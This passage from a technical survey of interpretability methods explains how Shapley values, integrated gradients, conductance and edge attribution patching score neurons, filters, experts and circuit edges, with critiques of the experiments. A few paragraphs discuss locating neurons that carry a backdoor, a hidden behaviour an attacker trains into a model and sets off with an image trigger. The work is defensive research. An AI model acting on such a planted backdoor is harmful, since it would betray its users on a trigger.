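The modes require no extra runs of the network, because each run already produces the whole output. By the efficiency axiom, the modes of all filters add up to the normal images minus the images that the network produces with every filter ablated. By additivity, averaging a filter's mode over the mouth's pixels gives its Shapley value for the mouth's average brightness. A judgement such as "the face is smiling" is not a sum over pixels, so its Shapley values have to be computed in a separate game.

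Dixit and colleagues applied MSA to three kinds of network. In each, they ablated units by setting their outputs to zero or leaving them out of the computation.

**Digit classifiers.** Dixit and colleagues first studied networks with one hidden layer that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained some without regularisation and others with L1 or L2 regularisation, which penalises the weights' absolute values or their squares, respectively. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks and to 50% in the unregularised ones. Removing the other 160 did not affect the regularised networks and slightly harmed the unregularised ones. Regularisation had therefore concentrated the computation in a few neurons.

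To measure this concentration, Dixit and colleagues squared each neuron's value, divided by the sum of the squares to get a share p(i), and computed

D = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log n.

D is 1 if all n neurons contribute equally and 0 if a single neuron makes the entire contribution. If 40 of 200 neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, D is about 0.70. Among the digits, 9 had the highest D and 1 the lowest. The network relied on similar neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

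The size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value in unregularised networks with about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum needed for the task. With L1 regularisation, the correlation was high at every network size.

Mixtral 8x7B is a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each, 256 in total, and it sends each token to two experts per layer. Dixit and colleagues scored the experts on nine tasks, covering arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. In the early layers, the same experts mattered for all the tasks. From layer 6 onwards, counting from zero, experts that mattered for one kind of task mattered much less for the others.

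Removing one expert in layer 1 lowered average accuracy over the nine tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. This is a leave-one-out effect, so 256 single removals would also have found this expert, whereas the Shapley values used about 256,000 coalitions.

Dixit and colleagues then ranked the experts by their values on the arithmetic tasks and removed them in that order while testing the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Testing on different problems from those used for ranking is a better check than reusing the arithmetic prompts.

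| Experts removed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | About 65% |
| The lowest-ranked expert | Slightly above 65% |
| The 5 lowest-ranked | Down 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest-ranked | Down 14% |
| The highest-ranked expert | Down about as much as with the 70 lowest removed |
| The 40 highest-ranked | 0% |

The ranking clearly separates the most important experts from the rest. The order at the bottom is less reliable, because it comes from only 90 arithmetic prompts. The model averaged about 0.78 on these, so the mean value per expert is about 0.003. If an expert's value varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.03, its standard error would also be about 0.003. The gain from removing the lowest-ranked expert is therefore weak evidence that this expert is harmful.

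**Filters in an image generator.** The third network had 1,987 filters in six layers and generated faces. Filters in the first layer contributed to large features of the face, and those in later layers to edges and textures. This is the reverse of an image classifier, whose early layers usually detect edges. The last layer's three filters produced red, green and blue.

Dixit and colleagues grouped filters whose modes correlated strongly, then removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned blond hair brown. Removing the group that drew teeth left a face smiling with closed lips. Removing the groups for eyes and teeth together left a dark patch around the eyes. These removals show that some groups control recognisable features, at least in the example faces. But the grouping used the absolute value of the correlation, so a filter that brightens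 the hair and one that darkens it can end up in the same group.

### Missing controls

Dixit and colleagues did not repeat any of the three experiments with mean or resample ablation. Zero ablation also credits a component for its constant output, so the rankings of the digit neurons and image filters may depend on the ablation method. For Mixtral, they do not state whether a token whose expert is missing goes to another expert or loses that expert's output. Losing the output damages the network more, particularly in coalitions with few experts.

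The removal tests on GSM8K also lack a comparison with other rankings. Removing 70 experts at random, or the 70 the model uses least, would show how much of the model's resilience comes from choosing experts by Shapley value.

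## Neuron Shapley and the search for the most critical units

Permutation sampling measures every unit equally often, so Dixit and colleagues used most of their 256,000 coalitions on Mixtral to measure experts that hardly matter. Image classifiers have far more units than Mixtral has experts, and researchers often want only the few most important ones. Ghorbani and Zou designed Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley (TMAB-Shapley) to find them. It abandons each permutation once the network stops working, and it stops sampling a unit once that unit is clearly inside or outside the top k.

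### The algorithm step by step

Before running the algorithm, the researcher chooses k, along with a performance threshold below which the network counts as dead, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ.

1. Put every unit in a sampling set U, and set all estimates to zero.
2. Draw a random permutation of all the units and score the intact network.
3. Ablate the units one at a time in that order. For each unit in U, run the network and record the drop in score as the unit's marginal contribution. If the score was already below the threshold before the unit's turn, record zero without running the network.
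4. Update the mean, variance and confidence interval of each unit in U. The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound.
5. Rebuild U. A unit belongs to it if the k-th largest estimate lies inside the unit's confidence interval and more than ε from either end.
6. Repeat from step 2 until U is empty, then return the estimates.

The algorithm still removes units outside U from the network when it reaches them, but it doesn't measure the effect. The published pseudocode leaves the score undefined after such a unit, and a NeurIPS reviewer called Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm "ill-defined". A correct program has to compute a new score just before removing the next unit it measures, because reusing an older score would attribute to that unit the drops that the skipped units caused. Each measurement therefore takes up to two runs of the network instead of one.

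Ghorbani and Zou's released code uses one script to sample permutations, and researchers can run many copies of it in parallel. A second script collects the results and updates U, and the program never drops a unit unless this script runs.

### The cost of truncation

Suppose a network has five units, D to H. Its accuracy is 0.80 when intact and 0.10 when fully ablated, and the threshold is 0.20. One permutation might go as follows.

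| Unit ablated | Accuracy afterwards | True contribution | Recorded contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| H | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.16 (not run) | 0.02 | 0 |
| G | 0.10 (not run) | 0.06 | 0 |

The recorded contributions sum to 0.62 instead of 0.70, so the estimates no longer satisfy the efficiency axiom. The estimates are too low for units that matter in small coalitions. If G helps only when few other units are intact, its estimate stays near zero no matter how many permutations the researcher samples.

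Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another. With a threshold of 20% and an intact accuracy of 74%, the values sum to about 54 percentage points, so over a quarter of the intact accuracy is not credited to any filter. Most permutations also ended before the algorithm had removed 1,500 of the 17,216 filters. A given filter is among the first 1,500 in about 9% of permutations, or roughly 260 of the 3,000 in this run, and its contribution is recorded as zero in the others. Nearly all the measurements therefore come from networks with more than 91% of their filters intact, so the ranking is close to that of a semivalue that puts all its weight on large coalitions.

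Later researchers changed the truncation rule. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, argue that recorded zeros make important neurons look weak when they happen to come late in the permutation, particularly in short runs, so they discard the truncated entries instead. If D contributes 0.33 in half of the permutations and comes after the cut-off in the other half, recording zeros gives 0.165 and discarding them gives 0.33. The second number is the average effect of removing D from a working network, which may be what a researcher wants, but it isn't a Shapley value. Held and Yang set their cut-off at half of the heads to avoid tuning a threshold for each dataset.

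### How units leave the sampling set

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler must choose which slot machines to play without knowing their average payouts. TMAB-Shapley treats each unit as a machine and its marginal contributions as the payouts, and looks for the k units with the highest average contributions.

The example continues with k = 2. We assume that every unit's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, that ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, and that the range in the Bernstein bound is 1. To keep the example short, the program checks the intervals only four times. Brackets mark estimates that it has stopped updating.

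| Permutations | Interval half-width | D | E | F | H | G | Units that leave U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 | D and G |
| 400 | 0.030 | (0.29) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | (0.02) | H |
| 1,600 | 0.0105 | (0.29) | 0.17 | 0.13 | (0.08) | (0.02) | F |
| 1,800 | 0.0097 | (0.29) | 0.17 | (0.13) | (0.08) | (0.02) | E |

The algorithm stops sampling a unit when the distance between its estimate and the second-largest estimate is at least the half-width minus ε. After 100 permutations, this threshold is 0.085 and the second-largest estimate is 0.16. D is 0.13 above that estimate and G is 0.14 below it, so sampling stops for both. It continues for H, which is only 0.07 below. E and F then swap ranks and swap back, and only these two need many samples. E is sampled longest because it is the second-largest unit, so its distance is zero and sampling continues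 until its half-width falls to ε.

The run takes 4,000 measurements, compared with 9,000 for sampling all five units 1,800 times, but this saving leaves the values imprecise. The algorithm has established that D belongs in the top two, but D's value could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.39. The stopping rule also doesn't determine the order of the units within the top k.

Ghorbani and Zou did not prove a guarantee for the top k, and a reviewer objected. Their intervals allow an error probability of δ for each filter at each check. With 17,216 filters and δ = 0.1, a guarantee for the whole list would need much wider intervals. In practice, the Bernstein intervals are so conservative that errors probably occur far less often than the nominal rate.

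### Removing filters from Inception-v3

In their main experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the 100 most important filters in Inception-v3. They used 25,000 ImageNet images to compute the values and another 25,000 to test them. Each permutation used a random batch of 128 images. They describe "zeroing out" filters, but they used mean ablation. The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

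| Filters ablated | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | Chance |
| 20 at random | No change |

Twenty filters are about 0.1% of the total, so the ranking finds filters the network can't work without. But random removal is a weak baseline because most filters have values near zero. Many of the top 100 were in the early layers, whose outputs feed all later layers. This may explain why removing so few was enough.

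This run cannot have met its own stopping rule. The hundredth filter, like E in the example, stays in U until its half-width falls below ε = 0.0001. With δ = 0.1 and a range of 1, the Bernstein bound needs about 70,000 samples for that, even if the contributions have no variance, and the run had only 3,000 permutations. The evidence for the list of critical filters therefore comes from the removal test, which uses separate images, rather than from the stopping rule. The test also roughly supports the order within the list, because removing the first ten filters did more damage than removing the next ten.

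To test whether redundancy affects the results, Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their SqueezeNet face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training. The filters' Shapley values clustered more tightly around zero, and the network still worked after almost half of its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-valued. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed its performance.

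### Filters for a single class

The same algorithm can search for filters that matter for one class, using class recall as the score. Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20% of filters (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy, then searched for the top 100 among the rest. They show results for the carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell classes. Removing the top 40 filters for a class sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, removing the top 10 reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%.

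This specificity comes partly from the design, because the search excluded filters important to the whole network. The samples were also small, with 25 images per class for computing the values and 25 others for testing, so the two carousel results correspond to five and two images.

Removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value hurt performance on the chosen class more than removing those ranked highest by weight size, response size or leave-one-out effect. With 25 images, recall can change only in steps of four percentage points, and removing one filter out of 17,216 will rarely change the network's answer on any of them. Most leave-one-out effects were therefore probably exactly zero, which makes that ranking weak. The Shapley computation used the same images but measured each filter's effect in many networks with other filters already removed, where answers change more easily.

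Class-specific filters were more common in the deeper layers. One zebra filter responded to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responded to dumbbell shapes, and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. Ghorbani and Zou also used Shapley values to find and remove filters responsible for biased predictions and vulnerability to adversarial images.

### The saving on SqueezeNet

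Ghorbani and Zou compared the bandit algorithm, TMAB-Shapley, with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters. Monte Carlo took about 100,000 samples per filter, while TMAB-Shapley took fewer than 10,000 for most filters and 8.7% as many on average. The values from the two methods agreed closely, with an R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988, although TMAB-Shapley is not designed to estimate the values accurately.

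With δ at 0.05, as in this test, the Bernstein bound would have needed about 86,000 samples per filter even with zero variance. Plain sampling therefore needed most of its 100,000 samples only because the bound assumes that removing one filter could change accuracy by up to 100 percentage points. The close agreement between the methods suggests that far fewer samples would have been enough for both, and Ghorbani and Zou also conclude that the bounds are pessimistic.

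They describe an elevenfold saving in runs of the network. Since a measurement can take two runs once most filters have left U, the true saving is between about sixfold and elevenfold. Truncation also avoids roughly 90% of the runs for Inception-v3 and 80% for SqueezeNet, because in 100 random removal sequences these networks stopped working after losing about 10% and 20% of their filters, respectively.

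### Better ways to find the top k

The test by Guan and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check of the bandit, and the result was unfavourable. They were looking for neurons that carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger in the image. They used the attack's success rate as the score and a run of 5,000 permutations as the reference. After 50 permutations, 27 of the bandit's top 50 neurons were in the reference's top 70, compared with 46 for their own method.

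Their method places the neurons that look most important so far near the front of each permutation, so that the algorithm measures them before the network fails. They blame the bandit's poor result on its conservative bounds. With δ = 0.1 and a range of 1, the half-width after 50 samples is at least 0.14, so the bandit can hardly have dropped any neurons by then. The test therefore mainly compares two ways of ordering the removals, but it does show that TMAB-Shapley gives little benefit when the budget is small.

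*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing guarantee for input features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every feature the method returns has a value no more than ε below the true k-th largest. The method divides δ by the number of features and stops when the intervals on either side of the cut-off no longer overlap by more than ε. At any moment, this condition depends on only two features, the one in the current top k with the lowest lower limit and the one outside it with the highest upper limit, so the method samples just those two. In the five-unit example, it could stop after 1,600 permutations, when E's lower limit is about 0.16 and F's upper limit is about 0.14. On credit datasets, the new stopping and sampling rules reduced the number of samples by a factor of five on average. However, the intervals rely on the normal approximation, which can miss rare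 large contributions.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that finding the top k depends on the differences between units, whose variance is

Var(Δᵢ − Δⱼ) = Var(Δᵢ) + Var(Δⱼ) − 2 Cov(Δᵢ, Δⱼ),

where Δᵢ is a sampled marginal contribution of unit i. A method that makes the samples of different units rise and fall together can therefore rank them better without estimating any single value more accurately. Their method draws one random coalition and measures every unit against it, adding the unit if it is absent and removing it if it is present. This yields n contributions from n + 1 evaluations. A greedy version then concentrates on the pairs of units most likely to be on the wrong sides of the cut-off. They found that the best algorithm for estimating all the values is not necessarily the best for finding the top k.

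This method would need changes for a network like Inception-v3. It samples coalitions of every size equally often, so about nine in ten would leave a network that no longer works.

### Later uses and language models

Researchers have kept using the 2020 algorithm on small image classifiers. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) stops each permutation early and uses only 40 of them, which was accurate enough in its experiments to locate backdoor neurons. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, apply truncation and bandit sampling to the filters of ResNet-18. They train the network on a sequence of tasks and, after each one, freeze the filters with the highest values so that later training can't overwrite them. On ImageNet split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, ahead of the other methods that store no old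 data.

Vahedifar and colleagues replace the Bernstein bound with the normal approximation and drop the tolerance ε. As printed, their loop can't end, because the k-th filter's distance from the cut-off is always zero and its interval always has some width. Anyone who reuses the algorithm should keep a positive tolerance or set a maximum number of permutations, and report which one ended the run.

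Nobody seems to have run TMAB-Shapley on the individual neurons of a large language model. Held and Yang applied it to attention heads, and Dixit and colleagues sampled Mixtral's experts without a bandit algorithm. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's 32 layers as still larger players, with the inverse of perplexity as the score.

Other work studies single neurons in language models with different methods. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) classifies neurons as helpful or harmful for a task, using a score based on the cross-entropy loss. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, treat MLP neurons as players in a hedonic game, in which each player has preferences over the groups it could join. Their method finds stable groups of neurons whose joint ablation has non-additive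 effects, but it does not assign a value to each neuron.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, about twice as many as Inception-v3 has filters, so the number of neurons doesn't rule out running Neuron Shapley on a small language model. How much computation truncation would save is harder to predict, because it depends on how many neurons the model can lose before it stops working, which would have to be measured first.

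## Attributing to hidden units with gradients

Neuron Shapley measures a filter's contribution by removing the filter from many different versions of the network. Gradients take less computation, because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes them for every unit in one backward pass. A unit's gradient measures how fast the output changes as the unit's activation changes. But it describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas ablation replaces the whole activation. The usual way to estimate the effect of the whole replacement from gradients uses a version of the Shapley value with infinitely many players.

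### From tiny players to integrated gradients

In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied games in which each player is too small to affect the total noticeably. Sundararajan and Najmi derive the rule from that book, the Aumann–Shapley value, from the ordinary Shapley value. For a network that computes f and whose inputs move from a baseline x′ to their actual values x, they divide each input's change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, into m equal slices, treat each slice as a player, and restore the slices in random order.

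With many slices, whenever a fraction α of all the slices is in place, about a fraction α of each input's slices is in place too. The network is therefore close to the point x′ + α(x − x′), on the straight line from the baseline to the input. One more slice of input i changes the output by about (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m times the partial derivative at that point. Adding up all m slices gives, in the limit,

φ(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

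Economists use this formula to divide the cost of a project among its users. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied it to neural networks under the name integrated gradients.

The credits sum to the change in output. Along the straight line, f depends only on α, and by the chain rule its rate of change is

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency axiom.

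Averaging along the line matters because networks saturate. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the input is zero. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in input, which gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output.

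In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a finite number of points, usually between 20 and 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the credits and f(x) − f(x′) equals the numerical error of this approximation. A large gap therefore shows that the researcher used too few points, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that each credit is accurate, because errors in different credits can cancel.

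### How it differs from the ordinary Shapley value

For min(x₁, x₂), x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so it gets the whole credit of 1. In the ordinary two-player game, the output rises only when the second player arrives, whichever input that is, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi print values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the similar case min(5, 1), but their own definition gives 0.5 each there too.

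The ordinary Shapley value is also an integral along a diagonal, but of a different function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions Owen's multilinear extension, which turns a finite game into a polynomial. The polynomial gives the average score when each component has its own probability of being intact and is otherwise ablated. For the three-head game it is 3c(a + b − ab), where a, b and c are the probabilities for heads A, B and C. Its derivative with respect to c is 3(2α − α²) when all three probabilities equal α. Averaging this over α from 0 to 1 gives 2, C's Shapley value.

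The Shapley value thus keeps each component at full strength with probability α, whereas integrated gradients keeps every component at a fraction α of its strength. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, for an image with an all-black baseline, integrated gradients runs the network on dimmer versions of the image, while the Shapley value runs it on mixtures of black and original pixels, which are less realistic.

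### Conductance

Credit for inputs does not yet give credit for hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden unit y as the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα.

By the chain rule, the gradient for each input is a sum with one term for every unit in a given layer. The conductance of unit y keeps only the term for y, so the conductances of all units in the layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). This holds for each layer separately, so adding conductances across layers counts the same change in output several times, as does adding Shapley values from separate games for each layer.

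Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. The sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ over all inputs is the rate at which y changes along the path, so

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × dy/dα dα.

A program can compute this by running the network at a series of points between the baseline and the input. At each point, it multiplies the output's gradient with respect to y by the change in y since the previous point, and it then sums these products over all the points.

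The short form also shows how conductance differs from integrated gradients applied directly to a hidden layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes the network as G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's activations and G computes the output from them. Applying integrated gradients to G alone moves the activations in a straight line from H(x′) to H(x). Conductance follows the path they take as the input moves from x′ to x, and this path is usually curved.

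### An example that separates the methods

Take a network with one input x, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 2 max(x − 0.5, 0), output = min(h₁ + h₂, 1).

Both units start at 0 and end at 1. The first rises steadily, while the second stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5.

| Stretch of x | Change in h₁ | Change in h₂ | Change in output | Credit to h₁ | Credit to h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
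| 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Integrated gradients on the hidden layer raises both units at the same rate. The output reaches 1 when each unit is at 0.5, so each gets an attribution of 1/2. The ablation game with a zero baseline also gives each unit a Shapley value of 1/2, because the score is 0 with both units ablated and 1 for every other coalition.

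All three calculations use the same endpoints and differ only in the path between them. On the conductance path, h₁ produces half of the output before h₂ moves, and the output saturates soon afterwards. The straight line passes through points such as h₁ = h₂ = 0.25, which no value of x produces. Conductance therefore describes how the output builds up as the input moves from its baseline to its final value. The other two calculations describe the units' final activations, and the units are interchangeable on the final input. This description is more useful for someone who plans to ablate one of them.

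The route can also give nonzero credit to a unit whose value is the same at the input as at the baseline. Suppose h₁ = x, h₂ = 4x(1 − x), the output is h₁ × h₂ and the baseline is x = 0. At x = 1, h₂ is 0, as it is at the baseline, but its conductance is −2/3 and that of h₁ is 2/3. In an ablation game with a zero baseline, h₂ is a null player because the score is 0 for every coalition.

### Testing conductance by ablation

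Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For 100 images, they ablated each of the ten filters with the highest conductance alone. The resulting drops in score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation, but they consider the test biased towards the latter, because ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. When they removed filters together, in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 filters on average. Conductance also did better at choosing filters for new classifiers. Across four tasks, classifiers using only the five best filters were 69% accurate with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation, although the difference shrank to about three points with 20 filters.

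Shrikumar and colleagues asked instead whether the scores predict the effect of removing several neurons at once. In a digit classifier, they ablated the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their baseline activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 255 for both conductance and the plain gradient times the change in activation. It was 146 for DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. They measured the output before the final softmax step to avoid saturation, but conductance should have its advantage over a plain gradient when there is saturation.

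Ghorbani and Zou compared conductance directly with Neuron Shapley.

| Test | Conductance | Neuron Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | About 60 | 30 |
| Carousel accuracy after removing the top 10 filters for that class | 64% | 20% |
| Carousel accuracy after removing the top 20 | 40% | 8% |
| Face classifier's accuracy on balanced test faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 88.7% | 91.7% |
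| Filters removed to defeat an adversarial attack | 20 | 16 |
| Accuracy on clean images after that removal (74% before) | 53.2% | 67% |

In the carousel test, the gaps between the methods are 44 and 32 percentage points, or 11 and 8 of the 25 test images. On the faces, conductance required removing 105 filters for a smaller gain than Neuron Shapley achieved with far fewer.

All these tests remove groups of filters and measure accuracy or another metric, and Neuron Shapley estimates its values in the same way. Conductance divides up the score of one prediction on an intact network, so it contains no information about which filters still matter once others are missing. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using Shapley values to choose filters to remove, but weaker evidence that conductance divides the output wrongly. Gradients also didn't save much computation here, because Ghorbani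 and Zou report that the number of runs was of the same order of magnitude for both methods.

### Edge scores in transformers

Gradients save far more when the components are edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. Ablation games for edges need many more. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all of them with two forward runs and one backward run. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

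(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if a researcher patched that edge alone.

The estimate fails when the gradient is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) notes that this always happens if the loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the intact model's. Without a patch, the divergence is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero.

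Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average along a path. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on m blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, e (clean) and e′ (corrupted):

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m.

They found that m = 5 was enough. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP, as Wu and Barez (2026) observe in *Query Circuits*.

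EAP-IG takes gradients while the input moves, as conductance does, and multiplies them by the total change in activation, as integrated gradients on a layer does. It does not satisfy completeness. In the example with two hidden units, the gradient with respect to each unit is 1 until x reaches 2/3 and 0 afterwards, so EAP-IG gives each unit 2/3.

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input times change in activation (EAP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
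| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with many points | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ablation Shapley value, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

EAP estimates the leave-one-out effect correctly here, but a circuit chosen with its scores would leave out both units. EAP-IG overestimates the effect and keeps them. Hanna and colleagues similarly found that, in real models, EAP-IG's estimates of the patching effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's, but EAP-IG ranked the most important edges better.

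They then built circuits from the top edges, patched every other edge with corrupted activations and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG always matched or beat those from EAP. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits did not work at all below 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which the other methods scored highly. On the IOI task, activation patching did better than both gradient methods. Its circuits recovered over 80% of performance, while theirs recovered about 60% under the logit difference.

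Finding a circuit for a single prompt is harder than finding one for a whole task. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to individual multiple-choice questions about astronomy in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its circuits needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to do better than randomly chosen ones, and using more points on the integration path did not help. They attribute this to noisy gradients, which average out over a dataset but not on one prompt, and to scoring each edge separately. Their alternative scores the edges on several paraphrases of a question and keeps the best circuit. On questions from the MMLU benchmark, it recovered about 60% of the model's performance with 1.3% of the edges, so there were small circuits that EAP-IG had missed.

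### Gradients that cancel

Saturation can distort the scores from a path method as well as those from a single gradient. *EAP-GP* (2025) notes that parts of the straight line may lie where the gradient is close to zero, so points there add almost nothing to the score. It replaces the line with a path that follows the steepest gradient from the clean activation towards the corrupted one.

In attention layers, gradients can vanish for a different reason. A head computes a score for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the gradient of the output with respect to the score aⱼ is

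sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ),

where sⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight. If two tokens carry the same information, gⱼ equals gₖ and their terms cancel. Raising one score moves weight away from the other token, and nothing changes.

Suppose the attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the tokens contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the output per unit of weight. The gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Removing that score shifts its weight almost entirely to the second token, so the output barely changes, but removing both scores lowers the output from 0.99 to 0. This shift in weight is a form of self-repair, and Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

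Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward run alone and makes three changes to the backward one.

1. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. In the example, they become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The product in the formula rises to about 0.031, because the third token now counts for more.
2. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Otherwise, removing one component makes the layer amplify the others, which hides part of the effect.
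3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product at X = 3 is 180. The gradient times the change in X from a baseline of 0 is 360, because it counts the effect once through the query and once through the key.

The Shapley value also implies half of 360, since two factors that contribute nothing separately share their product equally. Integrated gradients gives exactly 180 without this correction, because the gradient of 20X² grows in proportion to X and so its average along the path is half its final value.

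Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the MIB benchmark, which measures how much of a model's performance a method's top-ranked edges recover at a range of circuit sizes. The main score is the area under the curve of recovered performance against circuit size, and higher is better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, blending input embeddings | 1.56 |
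| GIM | 2.13 |

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, patching each edge separately scored 2.30, slightly better than GIM's 2.24. On the benchmark's second metric, which measures how closely a circuit follows the intact model, GIM and EAP-IG were about equal.

The temperature change, which addresses the cancellation, seems to contribute least to the improvement. Edin and colleagues dropped one change at a time in tests on input tokens, where the full method scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Leaving out the halving often lowered the score by 0.2 or more, while leaving out the temperature change usually lowered it by a few hundredths and sometimes raised it. They did not repeat this test on circuits. They chose the temperature change to approximate the effect of removing all interacting scores together, which differs from a Shapley value. If either of two scores is enough for the output, a Shapley value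 gives each half of the credit, while the joint effect gives each all of it.

### Learning the order of removal

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) still uses gradients, but trains the scores instead of computing them once. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random number k of components that should stay intact and converts the scores into masks between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Each component outputs a blend of its own activation and its activation on a corrupted prompt, in proportions set by its mask. A gradient step then adjusts the scores to improve the output.

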